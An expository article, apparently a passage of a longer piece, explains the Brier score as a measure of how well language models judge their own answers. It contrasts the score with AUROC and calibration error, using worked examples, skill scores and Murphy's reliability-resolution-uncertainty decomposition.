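# The Brier score as a measure of how well a model judges its own answers, and how it differs from AUROC

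## Self-evaluation as a yes-or-no prediction

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how good a set of probability forecasts is. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Researchers now also use it to measure how well large language models judge their own answers.

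A model that has answered a question can also give a probability that its answer is correct. These probabilities can fail in two ways. They may be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which makes them useless for telling the two apart. Even if they are higher for right answers, they may not match how often the model is right, as when only half of the answers given a probability of 0.9 are correct. The Brier score depends on both how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones and how closely they match the model's accuracy, while AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the first and calibration error only on the second.

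### From an answer to a forecast

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic. The experimenters first ask the model a question, such as who the first president of the United States was. They sample its answer at "temperature 1", which means drawing it at random from the model's own probabilities instead of always taking the most likely words. They then show the model the question and its answer, "George Washington was the first president", and ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The prompt ends where the letter should come.

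A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the experimenters can read off the probability of "(A)" without having the model write anything. This number is P(True), the probability the model gives that one specific proposed answer is correct.

Other researchers read the words "True" and "False" directly. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the common spellings of each word and compares the two totals, so that any probability the model put on other words drops out:

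P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓF − ℓT))

Here ℓT and ℓF are logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If they are equal, P(True) is 0.5; if the logit for "True" is higher by 1.39, P(True) is 0.80. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same probe on ten models with downloadable weights, but takes the highest-scoring spelling of each word instead of the sum. Two studies that report P(True) may therefore get somewhat different numbers from the same model and answer.

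The forecast also needs an outcome, which a grader records as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Kadavath and colleagues graded trivia answers by comparing them with a reference string, and computer programs by running tests. Free text is harder to grade, so researchers often use a second language model, which can make serious errors. When Yeom and colleagues had people check about 300 answers to multiple-choice exam questions, the reviewers marked 37.9% correct, while the automated judge had marked 66.0% correct. The gap in accuracy between English and Hindi questions was 0.038 using the judge's labels, but 0.198 when the chosen option letter was matched against the answer key. Every measure of self-evaluation is calculated from such labels, so a lenient grader can make well-calibrated probabilities look underconfident.

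After grading, each question yields a probability between 0 and 1 and a label of 0 or 1. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) states the task this way, as binary classification. The question may have thousands of possible answers, but the probability is a forecast of a single yes-or-no event, whether the given answer is right. The scoring is the same wherever the probability comes from. Here, an *evaluator* is whatever produces it, whether that is the model itself when prompted, an extra output layer trained for the purpose, or a separate classifier.

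### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True) requires a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a probability they could get before anyone proposes one. This is P(IK), for "I know", the probability a model gives that it knows the answer to a question. They considered asking the model in plain language how confident it was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, but saw no major gains in early experiments. Instead, they used a "head", a small additional output on the model that produces one probability and no text.

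To train the head, the experimenters drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and graded them. If 20 were correct, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The training loss is lowest when the head outputs the fraction of correct answers, here 0.67. To compute AUROC and Brier scores, however, the experimenters needed a yes-or-no outcome for each question, which they set to 1 when more than half of the sampled answers were correct. An output of 0.67 for this question therefore matches the model's success rate but is below the outcome of 1.

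"Know" is a loose word for what P(IK) captures, because the target is the model's success rate, which includes lucky answers. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out to Kadavath and colleagues that a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 would succeed about three times in four by picking integers at random. Its P(IK) should then be about 0.75, even if it knows nothing about composite numbers.

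P(True) also differs from P(IK) in what it estimates: whether a particular answer is correct, which is a fact about the world, rather than whether the model will answer the question correctly, which can vary between models. (Kadavath and colleagues admit that a head trained to predict P(IK) might instead learn how hard a question is for anyone.) If a model gets a question right in three attempts out of ten, the ideal P(IK) is 0.3 for all ten attempts, while the ideal P(True) is close to 1 for the three right answers and close to 0 for the seven wrong ones. P(IK) can't be used to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same question, but it is available before the model starts answering.

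The distinction also applies to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train such models to state one confidence before thinking and another after answering. The target for the first is the share of correct answers over several attempts at the same prompt, and the target for the second is whether the model's one answer was correct. They argue that using a single target for both would train the model to predict something it cannot yet observe.

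Kadavath and colleagues' long-term goal was honesty, because a system must be able to estimate its confidence before it can report it faithfully. Self-evaluation also has more immediate uses. A system can abstain when it gives its answer a low probability of being correct, which is the use Phalod has in mind. Its operators can also accept only the answers the model rates as likely to be correct, so Kadavath and colleagues compare the accuracy of answers with P(True) above 0.5 with the accuracy of all answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adds the case of automated agents, where the model's confidence determines whether the software acts, asks the user or stops.

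### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

The *base rate*, written π, is the share of answers in the test set that are correct. It describes the answers, not the evaluator, but an evaluator that uses only π can still score well on some measures.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The same has to hold at every other value the evaluator uses. With real data this is impossible to check exactly, because an evaluator may never give the same probability twice, so researchers sort the predictions into groups, or bins, of similar probability. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over these bins:

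ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |aₘ − pₘ|

Bin m holds nₘ of the N answers, aₘ is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and pₘ is their average probability. A score of zero is perfect.

As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain, the reported error depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify. Guo and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each.

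*Discrimination* is the ability to give correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each point on the curve corresponds to a cut-off between 1 and 0, with every answer accepted if its probability is at or above that cut-off. The curve plots the share of correct answers that are accepted against the share of wrong answers that are accepted as the cut-off falls from 1 to 0.

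More simply, the area is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. To compute the area, one compares every diseased patient with every healthy one, scores each pair 1 if the diseased patient has the higher rating, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and averages the scores. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale. The average over the 2,958 pairs was 0.893.

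In self-evaluation, correct answers take the place of the diseased patients, and wrong answers take the place of the healthy ones. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher probability than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Ten answers, three evaluators

Suppose a model has answered ten questions and got five right, so π = 0.5. Three evaluators each give every answer a probability of being correct.

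| Evaluator | Probabilities for the 5 correct answers | Probabilities for the 5 wrong answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant evaluator | 0.5 for all | 0.5 for all | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two-level evaluator | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Overconfident ranker | 0.99 for all | 0.90 for all | 1.00 | 0.455 |

The ECE can be calculated by grouping answers by their assigned probability and comparing that probability with the fraction that are correct. The constant evaluator gives all ten answers 0.5, and five are correct, so its ECE is 0. The two-level evaluator gives 0.8 to five answers, four of which are correct, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which is correct, so its ECE is also 0. The overconfident ranker gives 0.99 to the five correct answers, a gap of 0.01, and 0.90 to the five wrong answers, a gap of 0.90. Each group holds half of the answers,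 so its ECE is (0.01 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.455.

The equal-width bins of Guo and colleagues give the same results with ten intervals, but only because each interval includes its upper edge, which separates 0.90 from 0.99. If those two values shared a bin, the ranker's error would be 0.445. Ten bins of equal count would not work here, because each would contain one answer and the two-level evaluator would get an ECE of 0.32 despite its perfect match.

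For AUROC there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Under the two-level evaluator they fall out like this:

| Correct answer gets | Wrong answer gets | Number of pairs | Score per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 × 1 = 4 | ½ | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 × 4 = 4 | ½ | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 20, and 20 / 25 = 0.80. The constant evaluator ties on all 25 pairs, so it scores 12.5 / 25 = 0.5. The overconfident ranker ranks every pair correctly because 0.99 is greater than 0.90.

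The overconfident ranker has the best AUROC but the worst ECE, and the other two evaluators tie on ECE. Neither measure is a satisfactory way to choose among them. The ranker orders the answers perfectly, but it assigns 0.90 to answers that are never right, so an operator who accepts everything above 0.5 will accept all ten. This doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the probabilities and would still be 1 if 0.99 and 0.90 were replaced with 0.6 and 0.1. The constant evaluator needs only the base rate to reach an ECE of zero, but it gives an operator no reason to trust one answer over another. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a degenerate case, perfectly calibrated and uninformative.

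Real evaluators are less extreme, but the conflict still occurs. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet on 99 trivia questions and compared its P(True) with the confidence it stated along with each answer. P(True) had the better AUROC, 0.959 against 0.937, but the worse ECE, 0.0745 against 0.0477. With only 99 questions, differences of that size could be partly due to chance. For a DeepSeek model on the same test, the stated confidence was better on both measures.

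Researchers disagree about which measure should take priority when AUROC and calibration conflict. Phalod relies mainly on measures of ranking and reports calibration as a supporting analysis, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment. Kadavath and colleagues noted in the glossary of their 2022 paper that the best AUROC sometimes does not coincide with good calibration. They proposed the Brier score, which has a chance value of 0.25 on binary choices, because Brier scores "combine the discriminative power of self-evaluation with calibration".

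## How the Brier score is computed and what 0.25 means

Written out as a formula, the Brier score is

B = (1/N) · Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of answers, qᵢ is the probability the evaluator gives to answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The best possible score is 0, for an evaluator that gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. The worst is 1, for an evaluator that does the reverse.

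The three evaluators from the ten-answer example get these scores:

| Evaluator | Squared errors, 5 correct answers | Squared errors, 5 wrong answers | Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant evaluator | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two-level evaluator | 0.04 four times, 0.64 once | 0.04 four times, 0.64 once | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Overconfident ranker | 0.0001 each | 0.81 each | 0.405 | 1.00 | 0.455 |

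The two-level evaluator has the best Brier score, although the ranker beats it on AUROC and the constant evaluator ties with it on ECE. Nearly all of the ranker's Brier score comes from the five wrong answers it rated at 0.90. It orders the answers perfectly but has a worse Brier score than the constant evaluator, which assigns 0.5 to every answer. If the ranker assigned 0.6 to correct answers and 0.1 to wrong ones, instead of 0.99 and 0.90, its AUROC would stay at 1 and its Brier score would fall to 0.085.

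The stated probability has to refer to the event that counts as 1, but a model may give the probability of a different event. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all about events after the models' training data ended. The prompt asked for an answer and then for a confidence, from 0 to 100, that the outcome would be "yes". GPT-5.2 gave only one probability below 0.5. If its answers had matched its probabilities, it would have been right about 40% of the time, because 40% of the outcomes were "yes", but it was right 65.3% of the time. Most likely GPT-5.2 often gave its confidence in its chosen answer, so a confident and correct "no" was scored as a confident and wrong "yes". Nel interprets its Brier score of 0.433 as severe overconfidence, but some of the apparent overconfidence probably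 comes from a misunderstanding of the prompt.

### Ten rain forecasts

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades about how to grade forecasts. A forecaster who knows the grading system can ignore it or "hedge" by issuing the forecast that will score well instead of the one they believe. Brier (1950) pointed out in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that it is often easier to analyse how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that would not push forecasters in any undesirable direction, and he thought this was possible if they stated probabilities.

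His example is a set of ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart, and so gave the same probability every time, would have done best by saying 30%, for a score of 0.42. But nobody knows in advance how often it will rain. If past records had suggested 20%, a forecaster who repeated that figure would have scored 0.44. A forecaster therefore gets some credit for predicting that a period will be wetter than usual, even without knowing which days will be wet.

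Bold forecasts help only if the forecaster has the skill to justify them. Brier wrote that someone who forecasts only zeros and ones without that skill is "fooling nobody but himself". The Bureau had been testing the score on six-hour rain forecasts for several months, and some forecasters disliked it. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at finding how rarely anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

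Brier's scores are twice as large as those from the modern formula because he added up the squared errors for every possible outcome. A 70% forecast of rain is also a 30% forecast of no rain, and with two outcomes both errors are the same size. His scale therefore runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. On the modern scale, his forecasts score 0.095, and the two constant forecasts score 0.21 and 0.22. On Brier's scale, always saying 0.5 scores 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the two-level evaluator scores 0.32.

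Both versions are still in use. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), which scores forecasts of a football match, adds the squared errors for win, draw and loss, halves the sum, and reverses the sign so that higher is better. A widely used Python function, scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss*, has a setting called "scale_by_half" that controls whether the score is halved. On multiple-choice questions, the score also depends on whether one scores every option or only the chosen answer. A model that does no better than chance on four options, and gives each a probability of 0.25, scores 0.75 by Brier's original formula and 0.375 if one halves the result. If one scores only whether its chosen answer is right, as self-evaluation does, it scores 0.1875 on average. A reported Brier score near 0.4 could therefore mean a poor evaluator or a fairly good one, depending on the formula.

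### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose an answer is correct with probability p, and the evaluator says q. With probability p the squared error is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The evaluator's estimate, q, does not affect p(1 − p). The other part, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an estimate of 0.7, 0.25 for an estimate of 0.5, and 0.30 for an estimate of 1 (certainty).

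Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) call a rule strictly proper if forecasters do best, on average, only by reporting the forecast they believe. They argue that such rules encourage careful and honest assessment.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose a score averages the absolute differences between probability and outcome instead of the squared ones. If an evaluator's true estimate p is 0.7, its expected error is 0.42 if it reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if it reports 1. The evaluator minimizes its expected error by reporting 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever p is below. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) uses this linear score as its example of a score that rewards hedging. ECE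 is not proper either, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, which is why the constant evaluator could reach zero.

In self-evaluation, an answer the model has already given is either right or wrong, so the probability p that it is correct can be read as the share of correct answers among all the answers the evaluator can't tell apart from it. The two-level evaluator gives exactly these shares for its two groups, and it can't do better without some way to distinguish the answers within a group. The constant evaluator also gives the correct share for its single group, but it scores 0.25 instead of 0.16 because it has less information about which answers are correct.

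The guarantee covers only the event being scored. Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) head to output a success rate but scored it against a yes-or-no outcome. If the model gets a question right two times in three and the outcome is scored as yes, an output of exactly two thirds adds 0.11 to the sum. An output of 1 would add nothing, although it would describe the model's abilities less accurately.

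Since only the square of the error matters, an overestimate is penalized as much as an equal underestimate, and small errors are penalized very little. An evaluator that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to its expected score. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025), a commentary for medical researchers, repeats an example that many people find counterintuitive. One model assigns a 0% chance to an event whose true chance is 10%, and another assigns 25%. The first model gets the better expected score, 0.10 against 0.1125, because 0 is closer to 0.10 than 0.25 is. In the same way, if an answer has a 90% chance of being right, claiming certainty gets a better expected score than claiming 75%. The Brier score therefore does not reflect the view that false certainty is much worse than excessive caution.

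### What an uninformed evaluator scores

An evaluator with no information to help it tell right answers from wrong ones must still give probabilities, and its Brier score depends on how it chooses them. The table gives the expected score for five strategies, where π is the base rate.

| Strategy | Expected Brier score | If 50% are correct | If 90% are correct | If 10% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
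| Always say 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say the base rate | π(1 − π) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Say a random number between 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Say 0 or 1 at the toss of a coin | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always say "certainly correct" | 1 − π | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An evaluator that assigns every answer a 0.5 probability of being correct is off by 0.5 whether the answer is right or wrong, so its Brier score is exactly 0.5² = 0.25 on any set of answers.

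An evaluator that assigns the same probability c to every answer has a Brier score of π(1 − π) + (c − π)², where π is the base rate, the fraction of answers that are correct. This is the formula from the last section with π in place of p. The score is lowest when c = π, where it equals π(1 − π). This minimum is 0.25 when half of the answers are correct, and it falls towards zero as the model becomes nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

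Random probabilities score worse on average than a constant 0.5, which scores 0.25. If the evaluator draws its probability uniformly between 0 and 1, its average score is 1/3, the average squared distance to either end of that range. If it picks 0 or 1 at random, its squared error is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its average score is 0.5.

An evaluator that gives every answer a 100% probability of being correct has an error of 1 on each wrong answer and 0 on each right one, so its Brier score equals the model's error rate. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the score is 0.10. Giving every answer the base rate of 90% instead would score 0.09. Total overconfidence raises the score by only 0.01 here, and a reader who saw only the 0.10 might think the evaluator was excellent.

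All five strategies have an AUROC of 0.5 (on average, for the random ones), as does any uninformed strategy on any test set. The Brier score of an uninformed strategy depends on the strategy and the test set. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that no proper score would avoid this. They call a score *equitable* if all constant forecasts get the same expected value. A strictly proper score must give a forecaster who believes the probability is π a better expected value for reporting π than for reporting anything else, so constant forecasts can't all have the same expected score. Their proof covers scores that, like the Brier score, are averages over separate forecasts, and they suspect that the result holds more widely.

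Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that there is no unique benchmark for skill. For example, at a base rate of 90%, an evaluator that scores 0.25 looks better than one that gives random numbers but much worse than one that always gives the base rate. They suggest either requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformed strategy, or dropping the word "skill" and comparing forecasters with one another.

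### When to compare a score with 0.25

The chance value of 0.25 fits one of Kadavath and colleagues' tests. They took existing multiple-choice questions, kept the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option for each, and asked the model separately whether each option was true or false. Exactly half of the proposed answers were correct, so the base rate was 0.5. An evaluator that always gave that probability would score 0.25, and no uninformed strategy could expect to do better.

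*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) also uses 0.25 as its reference, for the same reason. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains about 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as whether a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The model reads results from related experiments and gives a probability that the hypothesis is supported. It is judging a hypothesis someone else wrote, not its own answer, but the scoring is the same. Each of the three domains is balanced so that half of the hypotheses are supported. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 had AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but neither scored significantly better than 0.25, so their probabilities, taken at face value, were not significantly better than a constant 0.5.

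When the model has produced the answers itself, however, the base rate is the model's own accuracy, which could be anything. If a model is right 90% of the time, an evaluator that scores 0.15 is below 0.25 but does worse than one that gives every answer a probability of 0.9. A low score is also easy to get when a model nearly always fails, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that this is why their smallest models got low Brier scores on programming problems. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) compares the situation to forecasting in a rain forest, where someone can get a low Brier score by predicting a 95% chance of rain every day.

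*Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, states that a Brier score "cannot be read on its own". Its statistical model forecasts whether a word will turn up in a given community in a given year, and it scores 0.067. The words turned up in 90.2% of cases, so forecasting 0.902 every time would score 0.088. Most of the gap between the model's score and 0.25 therefore reflects how often the words turned up.

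In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. They compared the scores with another reference value, 0.1875, which is the expected score of someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence. Five models did worse than this.

A score of 0.1875 is easy to beat for a model that isn't guessing. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right on 82.7% of the questions, so it could have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score of 0.103 beats 0.143 by less than half as much as it beats 0.1875. A model with the same accuracy and a score of 0.16 would have passed the test of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, even though its stated confidence would have given users no information beyond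 its average accuracy.

Fixed verbal labels also ignore the base rate. As a rough guide, Nel calls a score of 0.20 good calibration and 0.33 poor calibration. A score of 0.20 beats every constant prediction when the base rate is near one half, but when the model is right 90% of the time, it is more than twice the 0.09 that an evaluator would score by always predicting the base rate.

### Skill scores

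The most common remedy is to divide by the score of the base-rate strategy. The *Brier skill score* is

BSS = 1 − B / (π(1 − π))

The skill score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for an evaluator that always states the base rate, and negative for anything worse. The two-level evaluator has a skill score of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36, the overconfident ranker has one of −0.62, and the forecasts of new words have one of about 0.24. On Nel's forecasting questions, where always saying 40% would give a Brier score of 0.24, the best model was Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.227. Nel reports a skill score of 0.057 for this model, which means its Brier score was only about 6% lower than an uninformed forecaster's.

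Dividing by the base-rate score can change the order of the results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also gave their questions to one human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as Gemini's 0.103. But someone with that accuracy who stated 70.5% confidence on every question would score 0.208. The volunteer's skill score is therefore about 0.50, while Gemini's is about 0.28. By this measure the volunteer was much better at telling good answers from bad ones, and Gemini matched the volunteer's Brier score mostly because it made fewer mistakes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe lower Brier scores as better calibration, although higher accuracy can also lower the score.

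Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the skill score remains proper if the base rate comes from other data. But researchers usually take the base rate from the answers they are scoring, which makes the denominator depend on the outcomes too, and then the skill score is proper only in the limit of a very large sample. This matters little when researchers compare several evaluators on one fixed set of answers, because the evaluators share a denominator and the skill score gives the same ranking as the Brier score. It matters more for small test sets with extreme base rates. If a model gets 2 of 100 answers wrong, the denominator is 0.0196, and one more mistake would raise it by almost half. If the model makes no mistakes, the denominator is zero and the skill score is undefined.

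Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, chose a different correction. They wanted to compare "assessors", separate classifiers that read only a question and predict whether a given language model will answer it correctly. This is P(IK) from the outside, without any access to the model. Their 41 language models differed widely in accuracy, so the Brier scores were not comparable. They used a rescaling that the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. For each answer, with c for the model's average accuracy, it is

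W = [(c − y)² − (q − y)²] / d, where d = c² if q ≤ c, and d = (1 − c)² if q > c

The numerator is the improvement over an evaluator that always gives the average, c. The denominator is the largest improvement possible on the same side of c as the evaluator's probability. The score is the average of this ratio over all the answers. As with the skill score, a perfect evaluator gets 1 and one that always gives c gets 0.

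On a balanced set Winkler's score and the Brier skill score are identical. They come apart when the base rate is far from one half, as with three uninformed strategies for a model that is right 90% of the time:

| Strategy | Brier score | Brier skill score | Winkler's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Always say "certainly correct" | 0.10 | −0.11 | −1 |
| Always say 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.78 | −0.20 |

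The Brier skill score penalizes constant certainty slightly and a constant 0.5 heavily, while Winkler's score penalizes constant certainty more. A single wrong answer that an assessor had called certain contributes −19 to the sum, because Winkler's score divides by the most the assessor could have gained by going above 0.9, which is tiny. Someone who worries mainly about unjustified certainty in an accurate model may prefer this, but it also makes the average depend heavily on a few bad answers.

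Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each language model with 12 assessors, for 492 combinations. On held-out questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, most assessors had a Winkler's score close to 0, some slightly below it, and the best reached about 0.15. Raw Brier scores would not have shown this, because an assessor for a very weak or very strong model gets a low Brier score almost automatically.

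The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* says that raw Brier scores are hard to explain. It instead introduces a "Brier Index", a percentage where higher is better, as the main measure for the institute's benchmark of AI forecasters.

### Perfect probabilities can score badly

Dividing by the base-rate score does not solve every problem. Hoessly ran simulations that drew a true probability for each case from a chosen distribution, then used it to draw an outcome of 0 or 1. The simulations scored a forecaster that stated every true probability exactly. Nobody could do better than this forecaster without knowing the outcomes in advance. The table gives its typical Brier score, along with the base-rate score and skill score derived from Hoessly's figures.

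| True probabilities | Brier score of a perfect forecaster | Base-rate score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Clustered around 0.5 | 0.228 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Risk of being a smoker (26% smoke) | 0.168 | 0.194 | 0.13 |
| Risk of osteoporosis (7% have it) | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.17 |

The last two rows use risks that Hoessly estimated from a US health survey. The clustered probabilities follow a bell-shaped distribution called Beta(5,5), where most values lie between 0.3 and 0.7. (At one point Hoessly's text gives 0.200 for this case, but that figure belongs to a wider distribution.)

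Most of the cases here are close to a coin toss, so the best possible Brier score is 0.228, even though a score that high on a balanced set looks like near-total ignorance. The same can happen with P(IK). If a model gets each of a set of questions right in about half of its attempts, a head that predicts this probability exactly will still score about 0.25 when graded on single attempts. A score near 0.25 therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the evaluator is bad or the questions are unpredictable with the information it has.

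A high Brier score is harder to justify for P(True), because a sufficiently knowledgeable evaluator could in principle score close to 0. Hoessly considers a Brier score of 0 in medicine a likely sign of error, because real patients' risks are rarely 0% or 100%. For a model that checks simple sums, a score near 0 would be much less suspicious.

Hoessly mainly warns against comparing Brier scores between datasets. A forecaster that overstates every osteoporosis risk by 0.1 has a typical Brier score of 0.064. The perfect forecaster of smoking scores 0.168, which is worse, even though its probabilities are all correct. Here the skill score would rank the two correctly, because the osteoporosis forecaster barely improves on the base rate.

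But the correction fails when the base rates are equal. Hoessly added a random error of up to 0.2 in either direction to the evenly spread probabilities. The resulting forecasts score 0.179, much better than the perfect forecaster's 0.228 on the clustered probabilities, because the evenly spread cases are easier to predict. Half of the events happen in each set, so any correction based on the base rate leaves the order unchanged.

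This restriction is serious for self-evaluation because two models that take the same exam give different answers, which produces different sets of outcomes. One can safely compare two evaluators that judge the same answers, such as a prompted P(True) and a trained classifier. If each model judges its own answers, a lower Brier score may come from better self-knowledge, higher accuracy, or mistakes that are easier to spot. The same doubt applies to the comparison between Gemini and the human volunteer, even with skill scores.

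The score also varies by chance. With 300 cases and evenly spread probabilities, the perfect forecaster's score fell between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of the simulations. With 1,000 cases, the range was 0.154 to 0.179. So a difference of 0.02 between two test sets of a few hundred answers may be due to chance alone. When all the true probabilities lay between 0 and 0.2, the perfect forecaster scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate in 6% of the simulations with 300 cases.

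A low Brier score doesn't prove good calibration either. In another simulation, Hoessly compared a forecaster that was always 0.1 too high with one that was 0.1 too high or too low at random. Both scored 0.176, although the first overstated the event rate by about ten percentage points and the second got it right. Hoessly recommends checking calibration separately. One way to do this is to split the Brier score into a part for miscalibration, a part for how well the forecasts separate the outcomes, and a part that depends only on the base rate.

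## How the score splits into calibration and discrimination

Sanders (1963) analysed many short-range weather forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and described probability forecasting as two tasks. The forecaster sorts occasions into categories by how likely the event is, then labels each category with a probability. Sanders showed that the Brier score is the sum of a measure of the sorting and a measure of the labelling.

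The ten-answer example shows that an evaluator can sort well and label badly, or the reverse. The overconfident ranker sorts perfectly, with the right answers in one group and the wrong ones in another, but it labels the wrong ones 0.90 when the correct label is 0. The constant evaluator puts all ten answers into one group but labels that group correctly. Even the inexperienced forecasters in Sanders's data could label well and beat a constant forecast, except when the event happened very rarely or nearly always.

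### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Ten years later the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms, and this version became the standard one. To derive it, put all answers with the same stated probability into one group. Group m holds nₘ of the N answers, qₘ is their stated probability, and aₘ is the share of them that are correct. A share aₘ of the group has a squared error of (1 − qₘ)², and the rest have a squared error of qₘ², so the group's average is

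aₘ(1 − qₘ)² + (1 − aₘ)qₘ² = (qₘ − aₘ)² + aₘ(1 − aₘ)

The same algebra showed why honest probabilities score best, but here the group's share of correct answers replaces the true chance. It already separates Sanders's two tasks. The term (qₘ − aₘ)² is the labelling error, and aₘ(1 − aₘ) measures how mixed the group is. A group that is all right or all wrong adds nothing to the second term.

Murphy's version compares the mixing within groups with the mixing in the whole test set. The average of aₘ over all answers is the base rate π, so the average of aₘ(1 − aₘ) equals π(1 − π) minus the average of (aₘ − π)². Substituting this gives

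B = Σₘ (nₘ/N)(qₘ − aₘ)² − Σₘ (nₘ/N)(aₘ − π)² + π(1 − π)

The three parts are the *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty* terms. Confusingly, a high reliability value means bad calibration. The reliability term resembles ECE but uses squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the overall success rate, and a higher value lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score of an evaluator that always states the overall success rate.

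| Evaluator | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant evaluator | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two-level evaluator | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident ranker | 0.405 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.405 |

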